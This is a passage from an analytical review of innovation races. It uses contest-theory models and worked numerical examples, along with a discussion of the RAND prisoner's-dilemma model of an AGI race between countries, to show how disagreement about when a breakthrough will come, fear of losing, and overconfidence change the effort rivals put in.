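If the believer is right and λ is 0.5, the sceptic's doubt lengthens the average wait for the breakthrough to 5.2 years, from 2.8 years in a race between two believers.

The delay need not hurt the rivals, because two believers put in more effort than is best for them jointly, as do the identical players in *Distributional Competition*. Two believers would together earn an expected 56% of the prize after costs and discounting, while the best coordinated plan would earn 64%. A believer and a sceptic together earn 60%, so their disagreement recovers about half of the loss from competition. The rest remains lost partly because the believer makes most of the effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square.

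The believer receives most of this benefit. The race is worth 43% of the prize to it, compared with 28% if its rival had also thought the breakthrough was near. The sceptic earns 18%, three times what it expected but less than it would have earned as a believer.

Now suppose the sceptic is right and λ is 0.1. The breakthrough takes 26 years on average, about half as long as it would take two sceptics. The believer's extra effort brings this speed, but by the true odds the believer loses 14% of the prize on average, while the sceptic gains 6%. Two mistaken believers would do far worse, together losing 47% of the prize on average.

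### When the rivals pay up front

If each player makes a single payment at the start, its best response is √(V(r/λ + x_j)) − r/λ − x_j, where λ is the player's own belief and x_j is the rival's payment. If λ is 0.5 for the believer and 0.1 for the sceptic, r/λ is 0.1 for the believer and 0.5 for the sceptic.

A more extreme believer expects success so soon after investing that discounting hardly matters. For this player r/λ is practically zero, and the race looks like a plain Tullock contest. *Optimal Sequential Contests* makes the same simplification for very patient firms.

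| Who is racing | r/λ as each player sees it | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extreme believers | 0 and 0 | 0.250 and 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Two believers | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.243 and 0.243 | 0.485 |
| Believer and sceptic | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.249 and 0.117 | 0.365 |
| Extreme believer and sceptic | 0 and 0.5 | 0.229 and 0.125 | 0.354 |
| Two sceptics | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.155 and 0.155 | 0.309 |

Facing a believer makes the sceptic work very slightly harder when it pays as it goes, but when it pays up front, it cuts its payment by a quarter, from 0.155 to 0.117, or by a fifth if the believer is extreme.

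For the sceptic, r/λ alone is already twice the level at which the up-front best response starts to fall. The sceptic expects such a long delay that its own effort gives it only a small chance of the prize, and any effort the believer adds makes the sceptic's effort less valuable.

A believer may put in more or less effort against a sceptic than against a fellow believer. The ordinary believer puts in slightly more, 0.249 instead of 0.243, because it finds a fellow believer a slightly discouraging opponent. The extreme believer puts in less, because less effort is enough to give it good odds.

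In the up-front race, disagreement lowers total spending when measured against a wider range of benchmarks. The believer and the sceptic spend 0.365 in total. Two players who agreed on the arithmetic mean of 0.3 would spend 0.465, two who agreed on the geometric mean would spend 0.444, and two who agreed on the average of the expected dates would spend 0.411.

The sceptic stays out of the up-front race when r/λ + x_j ≥ V, where λ is its own estimate and x_j is the rival's spending. With V = 1 and r = 0.05, a sceptic with no rival would enter if its estimate were above 0.05. But a believer with an estimate of 0.5 spends 0.216 even with no rival, which is enough to keep out any sceptic whose estimate is below about 0.064.

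A sceptic who thinks λ is 0.06 would race against a fellow sceptic, and each would spend 0.054. If a believer replaces the rival, the sceptic leaves. Total intensity still roughly doubles, from 0.109 to 0.216, although only one firm is now doing research. An outsider who counted the competitors would wrongly conclude that the race had become less intense.

In the pay-as-you-go race with quadratic costs, the sceptic never leaves, because the first small amount of effort costs almost nothing. A firm that must pay a fixed running cost to stay active will leave once the problem looks hard enough. In Moscarini and Squintani's race, a firm whose rival has already left continues until the prize times its expected hazard rate falls to its running cost. If the firms held fixed estimates and learned nothing from each other, the same rule would apply while the rival was still active. The believer's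 presence would lower the sceptic's expected profit but could not turn it into a loss. So a believer can drive a sceptic out when the cost is a lump sum, but not when it is a running cost the sceptic can stop paying at any time.

### When coming second brings a loss

This section has so far assumed that the loser wins nothing, but in some races it may end up worse off than if nobody had made the breakthrough. A firm can lose its existing business, and a state can lose military security. Tan assumes that the first side to achieve artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work) would gain so large an advantage that its rival would lose its sovereignty.

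Let D be the loss that a player suffers when its rival wins. In the pay-as-you-go race, the value of the race to player i is then

(λx_iV − λx_jD − x_i²/2) / (r + λ(x_i + x_j))

and maximizing it gives the best response

x_i = √(A² + 2λ(VA + Dx_j)) − A

where A is again x_j + r/λ. The new term contains the rival's effort, so the loss matters only to the extent that the rival is trying. A player with no rival behaves exactly as before.

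D covers only harm that a player could avoid by winning. It excludes Tan's main concern, a catastrophe that would strike both sides whoever won. Tan finds that such a catastrophe cancels out when a player compares going first with going second.

With D = 1, so that losing is as bad as winning is good, the efforts change as follows.

| Who is racing | Efforts with D = 0 | Total | Efforts with D = 1 | Total |
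|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two believers | 0.359 and 0.359 | 0.719 | 0.651 and 0.651 | 1.302 |
| Believer and sceptic | 0.287 and 0.094 | 0.382 | 0.418 and 0.136 | 0.553 |
| Two sceptics | 0.093 and 0.093 | 0.185 | 0.108 and 0.108 | 0.216 |

The sceptic now works 25% harder against a believer than against a fellow sceptic, compared with less than 2% harder when there was no loss to fear. It still thinks the believer will probably not succeed for many years, but the believer's effort now threatens it with a loss as well as a missed prize. The ceiling on the sceptic's effort has also doubled, from λV to λ(V + D), or from 0.1 to 0.2.

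The believer also reacts more strongly. With the loss, the rival's doubt lowers the believer's effort by 36%, compared with 20% without it. Near the equilibrium, an extra unit of effort from the sceptic would raise the believer's effort by 0.89 units, about twice as much as before. An extra unit from the believer would raise the sceptic's effort by 0.06 units, about ten times as much as before.

Fear therefore raises combined effort whatever the two sides believe, but it does so most when both are believers. The increase is 81% for two believers, 45% for a believer and a sceptic, and 17% for two sceptics. Fear also makes misunderstanding more harmful. If the believer and the sceptic each wrongly assumed that the other shared their view, their combined effort would be 0.759, 37% more than when each knows the other's view.

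A player may keep racing even when it would prefer that there were no race. By its own estimate of λ, the sceptic expects a loss of 0.36 from this race, measured in units of the prize. If it stopped working, the believer would be certain to win eventually, and the sceptic's expected loss would grow to 0.46. Two believers racing each other would also prefer no race, since each expects a loss of 0.30. The believer who faces a sceptic is the only player in the table who expects to gain from racing, and its expected gain is 0.16.

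## What changes if the breakthrough comes on its own clock?

In the races described so far, effort brings the breakthrough closer. If the breakthrough instead arrives at a rate μ that effort cannot change, effort affects only who is ahead when it comes. A player who believes μ is high still usually works harder than one who believes it is low, but the gap in their effort is smaller than the gap in their beliefs. The player who believes μ is low can work harder if leads grow over time, or if investing today locks a player into technology that the breakthrough will make obsolete.

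### What a unit of effort is worth

The following example is not taken from the literature. Suppose that effort adds to a player's stock of capability, such as trained staff and software. The stock decays at a rate of δ a year as people leave and methods become outdated. Each unit of capability adds b to the player's chance of being ahead, and the player who is ahead when the breakthrough comes wins V. As before, effort x costs x²/2 per year.

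By year t, a unit of effort made today has shrunk to e^(−δt), and discounting reduces the prize by a factor of e^(−rt). The breakthrough comes at time t with probability density μe^(−μt). Adding up over all possible dates gives the value of the unit:

∫ μe^(−μt) · e^(−rt) · e^(−δt) · bV dt = bV·μ / (r + δ + μ)

The player adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. The last unit costs x, so the best effort is

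x = bV·μ / (r + δ + μ)

The believed rate μ appears in both the top and bottom lines. A higher μ raises the chance per year that today's lead brings a reward (top), but it also shortens the period over which the lead matters (bottom), because the race ends when the breakthrough comes.

Suppose r is 0.05 and δ is 0.3. A sceptic who thinks μ is 0.05 expects a 5% yearly rate of payment over an effective period of 2.5 years, and exerts effort of 0.125bV. A believer who thinks μ is 0.5 expects a rate ten times as high over an effective period of 1.2 years, and exerts effort of 0.59bV. A tenfold disagreement about μ thus produces a 4.7-fold difference in effort.

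Work on natural resources adds the hazard rate to the discount rate in a similar way. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, study the owners of an exhaustible fuel who expect a substitute, such as controlled nuclear fusion, at a random date they cannot influence. If the invention would make the fuel worthless, its price must rise at the interest rate plus the hazard rate, or nobody would hold it. A lead in a clock race also loses its value when the breakthrough comes, but only after the leader receives the payoff. More generally, Shevkoplyas, in *The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for a class of differential games with random duration*, shows that a game with a random end date reduces to a standard game that never ends.

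Dasgupta and Stiglitz also warn that replacing a random invention date with its average can cause a large error. In the clock race, a player who was certain that the breakthrough would come in exactly twenty years would exert only 0.0009bV today, because almost nothing built now would survive until then. The sceptic also expects to wait twenty years on average, yet exerts more than a hundred times as much. About 86% of that effort is preparation for the chance that the breakthrough comes within the next five years.

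### How long a lead lasts

If both players' rates are far below r + δ, effort is nearly proportional to μ, so a tenfold disagreement produces almost a tenfold difference in effort. If both rates are far above r + δ, each player exerts close to bV and the disagreement has little effect. For instance, rates of 5 and 50 a year give efforts of 0.93bV and 0.99bV. The effect of the disagreement therefore depends heavily on how fast leads fade.

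In AI, rivals have matched new capabilities within months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and by seven months on average. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

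These lags imply rough values of δ. If an advance gives its developer an edge for seven months on average, δ is 12/7, or about 1.7 a year. The next table keeps r at 0.05 and the two beliefs at 0.5 and 0.05.

| Average life of a lead | δ | Believer's effort | Sceptic's effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0 | 0.91bV | 0.50bV | 1.8 |
| 3.3 years | 0.3 | 0.59bV | 0.125bV | 4.7 |
| 14 months | 0.86 | 0.36bV | 0.052bV | 6.8 |
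| 7 months | 1.7 | 0.22bV | 0.028bV | 8.0 |
| 4 months | 3 | 0.14bV | 0.016bV | 8.7 |

Short-lived leads reduce both rivals' effort, but they reduce the sceptic's far more. A lag is only a rough guide to how long a lead lasts, because it measures how soon rivals match a given model, not how soon the leader loses first place. American developers kept the lead throughout the period that Epoch AI measured.

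Leads might also grow. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulates competition between two economies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment erode an early lead in AGI. In others, the lead compounds because advanced AI speeds up AI research, wide use generates data for further learning, or the gains pay for more hardware.

If a lead grows at a rate of g a year, −g replaces δ in the effort rule, so effort is bV·μ/(r − g + μ) as long as g is below r + μ. When g equals r, the believer and the sceptic both exert bV, so their disagreement has no effect. When g is higher than r, the sceptic works harder because it expects the lead to have longer to grow. With g at 0.08 and r at 0.05, the believer exerts 1.06bV and the sceptic 2.5bV. The simple rule overstates this reversal, because a growing lead would eventually make victory certain,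 and further growth would then be worth nothing.

### Why the rival's effort does not matter

A player's effort doesn't depend on the rival, because one more unit of capability adds b to the player's chance of winning whatever the other side has done. A believer therefore works equally hard against a sceptic and against a fellow believer, and learning the rival's view would change nobody's effort. With δ back at 0.3, total effort is 1.18bV for two believers, 0.25bV for two sceptics, and 0.71bV for a believer and a sceptic, halfway between the other two.

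Here too, whether disagreement lowers total effort depends on which shared belief we compare it with. Two players who agreed on the arithmetic mean of the two rates, 0.275, would exert 0.88bV in total, so disagreement lowers effort by 19%. If they instead agreed on the average of the two expected waits, 11 years, they would exert 0.41bV, so disagreement raises effort by 73%.

For the rivals as a group, all of this effort is wasted unless the capability has other uses, because the effort cannot bring the breakthrough forward and equal efforts leave the odds of winning unchanged.

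The true clock rate affects who wins, unlike the true difficulty rate in the effort-driven race. Suppose V = 1 and b = 0.4, and the rivals start level. If the believer is right about μ, it wins 59% of the time. If the sceptic is right, the believer wins 71% of the time because it has longer to build a lead, but it also pays for its effort for longer. In that case, its effort costs 28% of the prize, after discounting, and adds only 12% of the prize to its expected winnings.

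Treating b as constant is a simplification. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the chance of winning follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, which is steepest when the rivals are level and flatter when technological uncertainty is greater. On this curve, a believer who pulled ahead would reduce the value of further effort for both sides. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989) finds that in a race with a fixed end date, both players work hardest when they are level. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) finds that this is not generally true when the race never ends. Rasmusen abandoned his draft because he thought it added little to similar papers.

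### When the believer waits

In the cases so far, work done today still helps when the breakthrough comes. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) studies a case where investing today rules out using the breakthrough later. Two firms can each invest only once, either in the present technology or in a better one that arrives at a random date outside their control, so a firm that invests now has to keep the old technology.

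If the better technology is unlikely to arrive soon, the firms compete to be first with the present one. At a somewhat higher arrival rate, the leader adopts the present technology and the follower usually ends up with the new one. At a still higher rate, the follower does better than the leader, so neither firm wants to go first, which economists call a war of attrition. When the rate is high enough, both firms wait for the new technology and compete over that.

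Both firms start to wait when the breakthrough's arrival rate reaches a threshold. The threshold equals the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate of demand, times the profit from having the market alone with the old technology, divided by the extra profit a firm earns from owning the new technology instead of the old when its rival has the new one. For illustration, if the difference is 0.035, the profit from having the market alone is 0.9, and the extra profit is 0.3, the threshold is 0.105 a year, or a mean wait of about nine and a half years for the breakthrough.

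Huisman and colleagues assume that both firms know the arrival rate. Suppose instead that one firm thinks it is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 0.02. The first firm now waits for the new technology, and the second can adopt the present one without fear that its rival will adopt it first, so their disagreement ends the race for the present technology. Expecting an early breakthrough therefore raises a firm's effort when today's work carries over, but can lower it when investing today commits the firm to a technology that will soon be second best.

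### The RAND model of two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, models a race between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each country chooses between baseline development and a faster strategy that gives less priority to reducing risk. In every round there is a fixed probability p that AGI does not arrive, whatever the countries do. Accelerating can therefore make a country more likely to get AGI first, but it cannot make AGI arrive sooner.

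The RAND model uses its own letters, and x is now a probability instead of an effort.

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Payoff to the country that develops AGI first |
| B | Payoff to the other country |
| x | Chance that a baseline country is first when its rival accelerates (below one half) |
| c | Cost to each country when AGI arrives, if either has accelerated |
| p | Chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round |
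| C | Return per round to each country before AGI, if both stay at baseline |
| D | Return per round to each country before AGI, if both accelerate |
| E | Return per round before AGI to a baseline country whose rival accelerates |
| F | Return per round before AGI to a country that accelerates alone |

The cost c covers dangers that both countries would share, such as misuse, loss of control over AGI, and instability that leads to war between great powers.

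Abraham and colleagues begin with a single round in which AGI is certain to arrive. If both countries stay at baseline, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance by 0.5 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but incurs the cost c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

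When AGI may take many rounds, the countries also care about what they earn in the meantime. On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives. If each country commits to one strategy for the whole race, mutual restraint is worth

(A + B)/2 + C·p/(1 − p)

to each of them, while accelerating alone is worth

(1 − x)A + xB − c + F·p/(1 − p)

A country whose rival stays at baseline therefore holds back if

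(1−p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The first factor is the chance that AGI arrives this round. The bracket is the net gain from accelerating alone if AGI does arrive. The right-hand side is the income the country gives up by accelerating alone in each round without AGI.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries share the same p, and they name differing perceptions as a subject for future work. If each country had its own p, the two could choose differently. For example, if the bracket equals 1 and C − F equals 0.2, a country that expects a 30% chance of AGI per round (p = 0.7) accelerates, because the left side is 0.43. A country that expects a 5% chance (p = 0.95) does not, because the left side is only 0.05.

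A country switches to accelerating when it puts the chance of a breakthrough at one in six per round. Two countries that expected chances of 20% and 60% would both accelerate, despite their wide disagreement. A disagreement matters here only if the two beliefs fall on opposite sides of the threshold, whereas under the effort rule every change in belief changes behaviour a little.

### Does the sceptic still hold back when its rival accelerates?

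The restraint condition applies to a country whose rival stays at baseline. Once the believer accelerates, the sceptic has to compare staying at baseline with joining in. It stays at baseline only if

(1−p)/p × (0.5 − x)(A − B) < E − D

The term c has dropped out, because both countries suffer that loss as soon as either accelerates. The sceptic can therefore no longer count avoiding catastrophe as a reason for restraint.

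Suppose c = 1. The bracket then equals 1 when (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 2, which makes the left side 0.105 for the sceptic. If staying at baseline earns the sceptic 0.2 more per round than accelerating, it does so, and the believer accelerates alone. If staying at baseline earns only 0.05 more, the sceptic accelerates too, even though it sees just a 5% chance of AGI per round. If E is lower than D, perhaps because a rival's rapid progress takes away markets well before AGI, the sceptic accelerates however remote it thinks AGI is.

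Abraham and colleagues write that in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. In the single-round game this follows from the payoffs. In the repeated game it also requires an assumption about D and E. They make that assumption in a note for one of their cases and give no values for D or E. They also mention that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. Part of the cost c would then reappear in the sceptic's calculation, giving it more reason to hold back.

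The believer may hold back if the sceptic is ready to follow. Abraham and colleagues consider an arrangement in which both countries start at baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. With the same numbers and C equal to D, the believer sees a 30% chance that AGI arrives during its one round in the lead, so the head start is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. But accelerating would also bring the loss of 1 when AGI arrives and an expected loss of 0.14 in income during the first round. These losses outweigh the head start, so the believer does better to hold back.

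But the threat deters the believer only if the sceptic would accelerate in response rather than stay at baseline, which requires E − D to be below 0.105. The countries must also be able to detect acceleration, which is why Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage and pre-emptive strikes to a similar game, and these strengthen the incentives to compete.

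### Which AI developments fit an outside clock?

AI research by the leading developers fits the effort-driven model better. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how AI systems could help build better AI systems, which could then build still better ones. A developer that worked harder on this would expect to reach the breakthrough sooner. RAND's fixed p leaves out this effect, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a growing stock of knowledge could raise the chance of AGI from one round to the next.

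The supply of computing power is closer to an outside clock, at least in the short run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. A single developer can compete for a larger share of the available chips but do little to increase world production this year. But over several years, the race affects supply. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

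Government decisions can also determine how soon a breakthrough comes. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. If a laboratory's next advance depends on chips it cannot buy, the date may depend more on officials abroad than on its own researchers. Similarly, a company that builds products on other firms' models can prepare for the next model but cannot make it arrive sooner.

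The same breakthrough can therefore depend heavily on one player's effort and hardly at all on another's. If a laboratory does 2% of the world's relevant research, doubling its effort raises the total by only 2% and hardly changes the date, whereas a laboratory that does 40% would raise the total by 40%. The hazard is then μ + λ(x₁ + x₂), where μ includes everything outside the two rivals.

A forecast date does not show how much of the hazard comes from an outside clock and how much from the players' effort. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and adds that many now expect AGI within a decade. If both forecasts are treated as even odds and the hazard is constant, they imply rates of about 0.029 and 0.069 a year. If the hazard came entirely from an outside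 clock, with r + δ at 0.35, a player who moved from the first forecast to the second would raise its effort from 0.076bV to 0.165bV, whatever its rival believed. If the hazard depended on effort, the player's response would also depend on how hard its rival was working.

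## What if each side overrates its own speed?

Two rivals may agree on how hard a problem is and still each expect to solve it first. Economists call this overconfidence and have proved theorems about it, mostly for one-off contests. In such a contest between two equals, overconfidence makes both sides work less, but in a race where the rivals spend on research as they go, a player that overrates its own speed works harder.

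### Overconfidence in a one-off contest

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, suppose that an overconfident player multiplies its own effort by some factor k above one when it works out its chances, but counts its rival's effort correctly. (They write the factor as λ, which here already stands for the difficulty rate.) In the simplest version, the player believes that the contest is worth

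k·x_i·V / (k·x_i + x_j) − x_i

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris assume that each player knows the other's k and considers it mistaken. In support, they cite a survey in which experienced financial managers thought other managers were likely to be overconfident but did not see overconfidence in themselves.

If the players are otherwise identical, the one with the higher k exerts less effort and so is more likely to lose. Raising either player's k lowers both players' effort. The theorem covers a wide range of cost curves, including the quadratic one. The next table gives example solutions for the simplest version, with V = 1.

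| k of players 1 and 2 | Efforts | Total | Player 1's true chance | Player 1's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.250 and 0.250 | 0.500 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.228 and 0.250 | 0.478 | 48% | 65% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.222 and 0.222 | 0.444 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 and 1 | 0.186 and 0.245 | 0.432 | 43% | 75% |
| 4 and 2 | 0.176 and 0.209 | 0.385 | 46% | 77% |

An example shows why effort falls. When two accurate players each exert 0.25, a little more effort raises a player's expected winnings by exactly what it costs. If player 1 then comes to believe that its effort counts double, it thinks it already has a two-thirds chance of winning. Extra effort also seems to count double, but there is less left to gain, so player 1 expects it to bring in only 0.89 per unit, while it still costs 1. Player 1 therefore cuts back to about 0.23, and player 2, facing less effort from its opponent, cuts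 back very slightly.

The same belief would have had the opposite effect on a player who was far behind. At an effort of 0.05 against 0.25, an extra unit of effort is worth 2.8 to an accurate player and 4.1 to one who believes its effort counts double. Overconfidence therefore encourages players who expect to lose and makes players who expect to win complacent.

Lien, Zhao and Zheng (2020), in *Perception Bias in Tullock Contests*, find that if one player judges itself accurately, both individual and total effort are highest when the other does too. Underconfidence therefore lowers effort as well. In the example above, a player who counts its own effort at half its true value exerts 0.208 against an accurate rival. Lien and colleagues also show that a player expects to do better the more it overrates itself, but its actual payoff is highest when it is accurate.

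### More than two contestants, and who enters

In a later version of their paper, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) extend the contest to n equally overconfident players. In the simplest version, each exerts

k(n − 1)V / (k + n − 1)²

If each of n players overrates its own speed by a factor of k, effort rises with k until k reaches n − 1, then falls. With two players, any overconfidence therefore reduces effort. In a larger field, each player thinks it will probably lose, so a little overconfidence makes extra effort look more worthwhile.

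Five players who judge their own effort accurately would each exert effort worth 16% of the prize, for a total of 80%. If each overrates its own effort by 53%, it puts its chance of winning at about 28% instead of 20%, and the total effort equals the whole prize. If each counts its own effort as four times what it is (k = 4), each exerts 25% of the prize, for a total of 125%. Each player then expects to gain 25% of the prize but on average loses 5% of it.

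An accurate player stays out of such a contest when the others together spend at least as much as the prize is worth. With five overconfident players, this happens for any k between about 1.5 and 10.5. When k is higher, the overconfident players are so complacent that an accurate one can profit by joining.

Overconfidence also makes more contestants want to enter. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that this holds even when overconfidence makes a given set of entrants work harder, which by itself would put others off. When it makes them work less, the contest looks attractive both because contestants think their odds are better and because they expect to put in less effort.

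Suppose each potential entrant could earn a quarter of the prize by doing something else. Two accurate players would enter and exert 0.25 each. If everyone has k = 2 and only two players enter, each reduces its effort to 0.222 and expects to earn 0.444. This attracts a third player, and all three then exert 0.25. Total effort is 0.75, up from 0.5 with accurate players, whereas the same overconfidence would have lowered it to 0.444 if entry had been limited to two players. Each entrant earns 0.083 on average, less than the 0.25 it could have earned elsewhere.

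However, a crowded field doesn't prove overconfidence, because entrants may also misjudge their chances by failing to take proper account of their competitors. *The Influence of Overconfidence and Competition Neglect on Entry into Competition* (Schüssler, 2018) treats this competition neglect as a separate source of mistaken beliefs about success.

### Underestimating the cost instead

*Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests* (Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst, 2011) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, an overconfident player judges the odds correctly but underestimates the cost of effort. This player works harder than an accurate one would, the accurate rival works less, and total effort rises.

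If one player thinks effort costs half as much as it really does, it behaves as though the prize were twice as large. In the simplest contest, with a prize of 1, it exerts effort of 0.444 and its rival 0.222, so it wins two times in three. After true costs, it earns 0.222 on average and its rival earns 0.111. Each would have earned 0.25 if the first player had been accurate, so here overconfidence puts that player ahead of its rival but leaves both worse off.

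An overconfident player can gain in absolute terms if it really is the more efficient one. Suppose the rival's effort costs twice as much per unit. If the efficient player underestimates its own cost by 20%, its true payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.459, because its extra effort discourages the rival, and that benefit outweighs the cost of the effort.

Only one of the two kinds of overconfidence makes a player feel safer. A player who thinks effort is easier than it is finds each unit less of a burden, but does not change its view of the odds. A player who overrates the effect of its effort sees each unit as more powerful, but also thinks it needs less additional effort. As Lien and colleagues put it, this bias enters both the top and the bottom of the fraction that gives the chance of winning.

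Santos-Pinto and Sekeris defend their definition by arguing that overconfident people overestimate their chances, but rarely overestimate the prize or underestimate the cost of effort. They also say the definition suits contests in which the players know the prize and the cost before entering. Research often doesn't meet that condition, because a firm may well misjudge the cost of building something it has never built before.

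### When does the slower player become the favourite?

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that however large a player's advantage in ability or cost, enough overconfidence makes that player the likely loser. For the simplest contest, a short calculation from their model gives an exact rule. Each player's true speed is multiplied by 4k/(1 + k)², where k is the factor by which that player overrates its own speed, and the player with the higher product is more likely to win.

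The factor 4k/(1 + k)² equals one for an accurate player and falls with error in either direction. It is 0.89 for a player who thinks itself twice or half as fast as it is, and 0.64 if the error is fourfold. A firm that is 20% faster than an accurate rival becomes less likely to win than the rival once it misjudges its own speed by a factor of more than about 2.4. For a firm that is twice as fast, the threshold is about 5.8. If it overrates itself by that much, it exerts half as much effort as its rival (0.125 against 0.25), which exactly cancels its speed advantage.

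In this contest, a slower player's own overconfidence cannot make it the favourite, because the factor is never above one. It can become the favourite only if its rival misjudges itself. In their work on unequal confidence, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that a different result is possible in a Lazear-Rosen tournament, in which the player with the highest output wins and luck raises or lowers each player's output. There, moderate overconfidence can make a player work harder than an equally able rival, and this extra effort can make a slightly less able player the likelier winner. If the gap in ability is large enough, no level of confidence makes the weaker player work harder than the stronger one.

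### From the contest to the race

Baye and Hoppe's equivalence between patent races and Tullock contests applies to races in which players pay up front, and discounting acts like an additional contestant. The next table gives solutions to the two races from earlier sections, with V = 1 and r = 0.05, for two players who make the same mistake about speed. These are worked examples, not published results.

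| Effort of each player | Both accurate | Both think themselves twice as fast as they are | Both think the rival half as fast as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off contest, no discounting | 0.250 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Up-front race, λ = 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| Up-front race, λ = 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.238 | 0.178 |
| Pay-as-you-go race, λ = 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.542 | 0.311 |
| Pay-as-you-go race, λ = 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.161 | 0.092 |

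In the up-front race, the contest theorem holds only if the players are very patient or the problem is easy. Otherwise, discounting acts like extra competition, and the two players behave as if they faced more rivals. Effort peaks when each player overrates its own speed by a factor of k = 1 + 4r/(λV), which is 1.4 on the easier problem and 3 on the harder one. On the harder problem, two players who each think they are twice as fast as they are spend 54% more than accurate players.

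In the pay-as-you-go race with quadratic costs, the sign reverses altogether. The equation for the best response becomes

x_i² + 2(x_j + r/λ)x_i/k = 2V(λx_j + r)

A higher k makes the left side smaller, so x_i has to rise whatever the rival does. In a one-off contest, a player who feels safe can save money by doing less. In the pay-as-you-go race, doing less also makes the race longer, and the player keeps paying until it ends. At λ = 0.5, doubling k doubles what each unit of effort seems to achieve but reduces the gain from winning only from 72% of the prize to 54%.

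The likely loser also changes. If λ = 0.5 and only one player believes it is twice as fast as it really is, that player exerts an effort of 0.493, its accurate rival exerts 0.379, and the overconfident player wins 57% of the time. The mistake still leaves it worse off, since the race is truly worth 26% of the prize to it and would have been worth 28% had it been accurate. The race is worth 24% of the prize to the rival.

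In the one-off contest, it makes no difference whether a player overrates itself or underrates its rival, since only the ratio of their speeds matters. In the pay-as-you-go race, a player that overrates itself puts in more effort, while one that underrates its rival puts in less because it sees less danger in taking its time. On the easier problem, underrating the rival lowers effort from 0.359 to 0.311. Knowing that a player thinks it is twice as fast as its rival is therefore not enough to predict whether its effort will rise or fall in this race.

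The result on entry carries over, at least in this example. If joining the pay-as-you-go race costs a quarter of the prize and λ is 0.5, two firms that judge their own speed accurately will enter, and a third will not. If every firm thinks it is twice as fast as it really is, three enter, and each works harder than either accurate firm would.

If the players' efforts don't affect when the breakthrough comes, the race is more like a Lazear-Rosen tournament, because the player who is most capable at that moment wins. Under the simple effort rule for such a race, a player who thinks each unit of its capability counts double also doubles its effort. It would become complacent only if it thought its lead was so large that more capability would hardly improve its chances.

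### "We are faster" and "the breakthrough is near"

Believing that the breakthrough will come early and overrating one's own speed both make a player optimistic, but the first belief also makes it think its rival's work is more productive. In the pay-as-you-go race between two sceptics, one raises its effort from 0.093 to 0.287 if it alone comes to think the problem is five times as easy. If it instead comes to think only that it is itself five times as fast, its effort rises to 0.246. The increase is smaller because this belief doesn't add to its fear of the rival.

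In a one-off contest without discounting, believing that the problem is easier has no effect, because λ cancels out of the odds, whereas believing that one is faster lowers effort between equals. Correcting the two beliefs also takes different evidence. A test showing that the rivals are equally quick would correct the belief about relative speed but not the belief about the problem's difficulty.

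Measures of overconfidence often don't separate overrating one's own team from underrating the difficulty of the problem. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* infers chief executives' confidence from when they exercise their stock options, and finds that firms run by overconfident executives receive more total citations to their patents, especially in competitive industries. The paper's model describes overconfidence as underestimating the probability of failure. An executive could do that by overrating the firm's researchers or by thinking the problem is easy, so the finding doesn't favor either account of a race.

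### Contests with more than one stage

An overconfident player's complacency can also disappear when a contest has several rounds. Chen and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Overconfidence and Strategic Behavior in Elimination Contests*, study four equally able players, one of them overconfident, who meet in two semifinals and a final. In the final, the overconfident player works less than its rival, as in a single contest. But it expects to win the final with little effort, partly because its rival will also ease off, so it places a high value on getting there. If the winner's prize is much larger than the runner-up's and the bias is moderate, this higher value outweighs complacency, and the player works harder than its rival in the semifinal. It can even have the best chance of winning overall, provided that effort strongly affects the odds.

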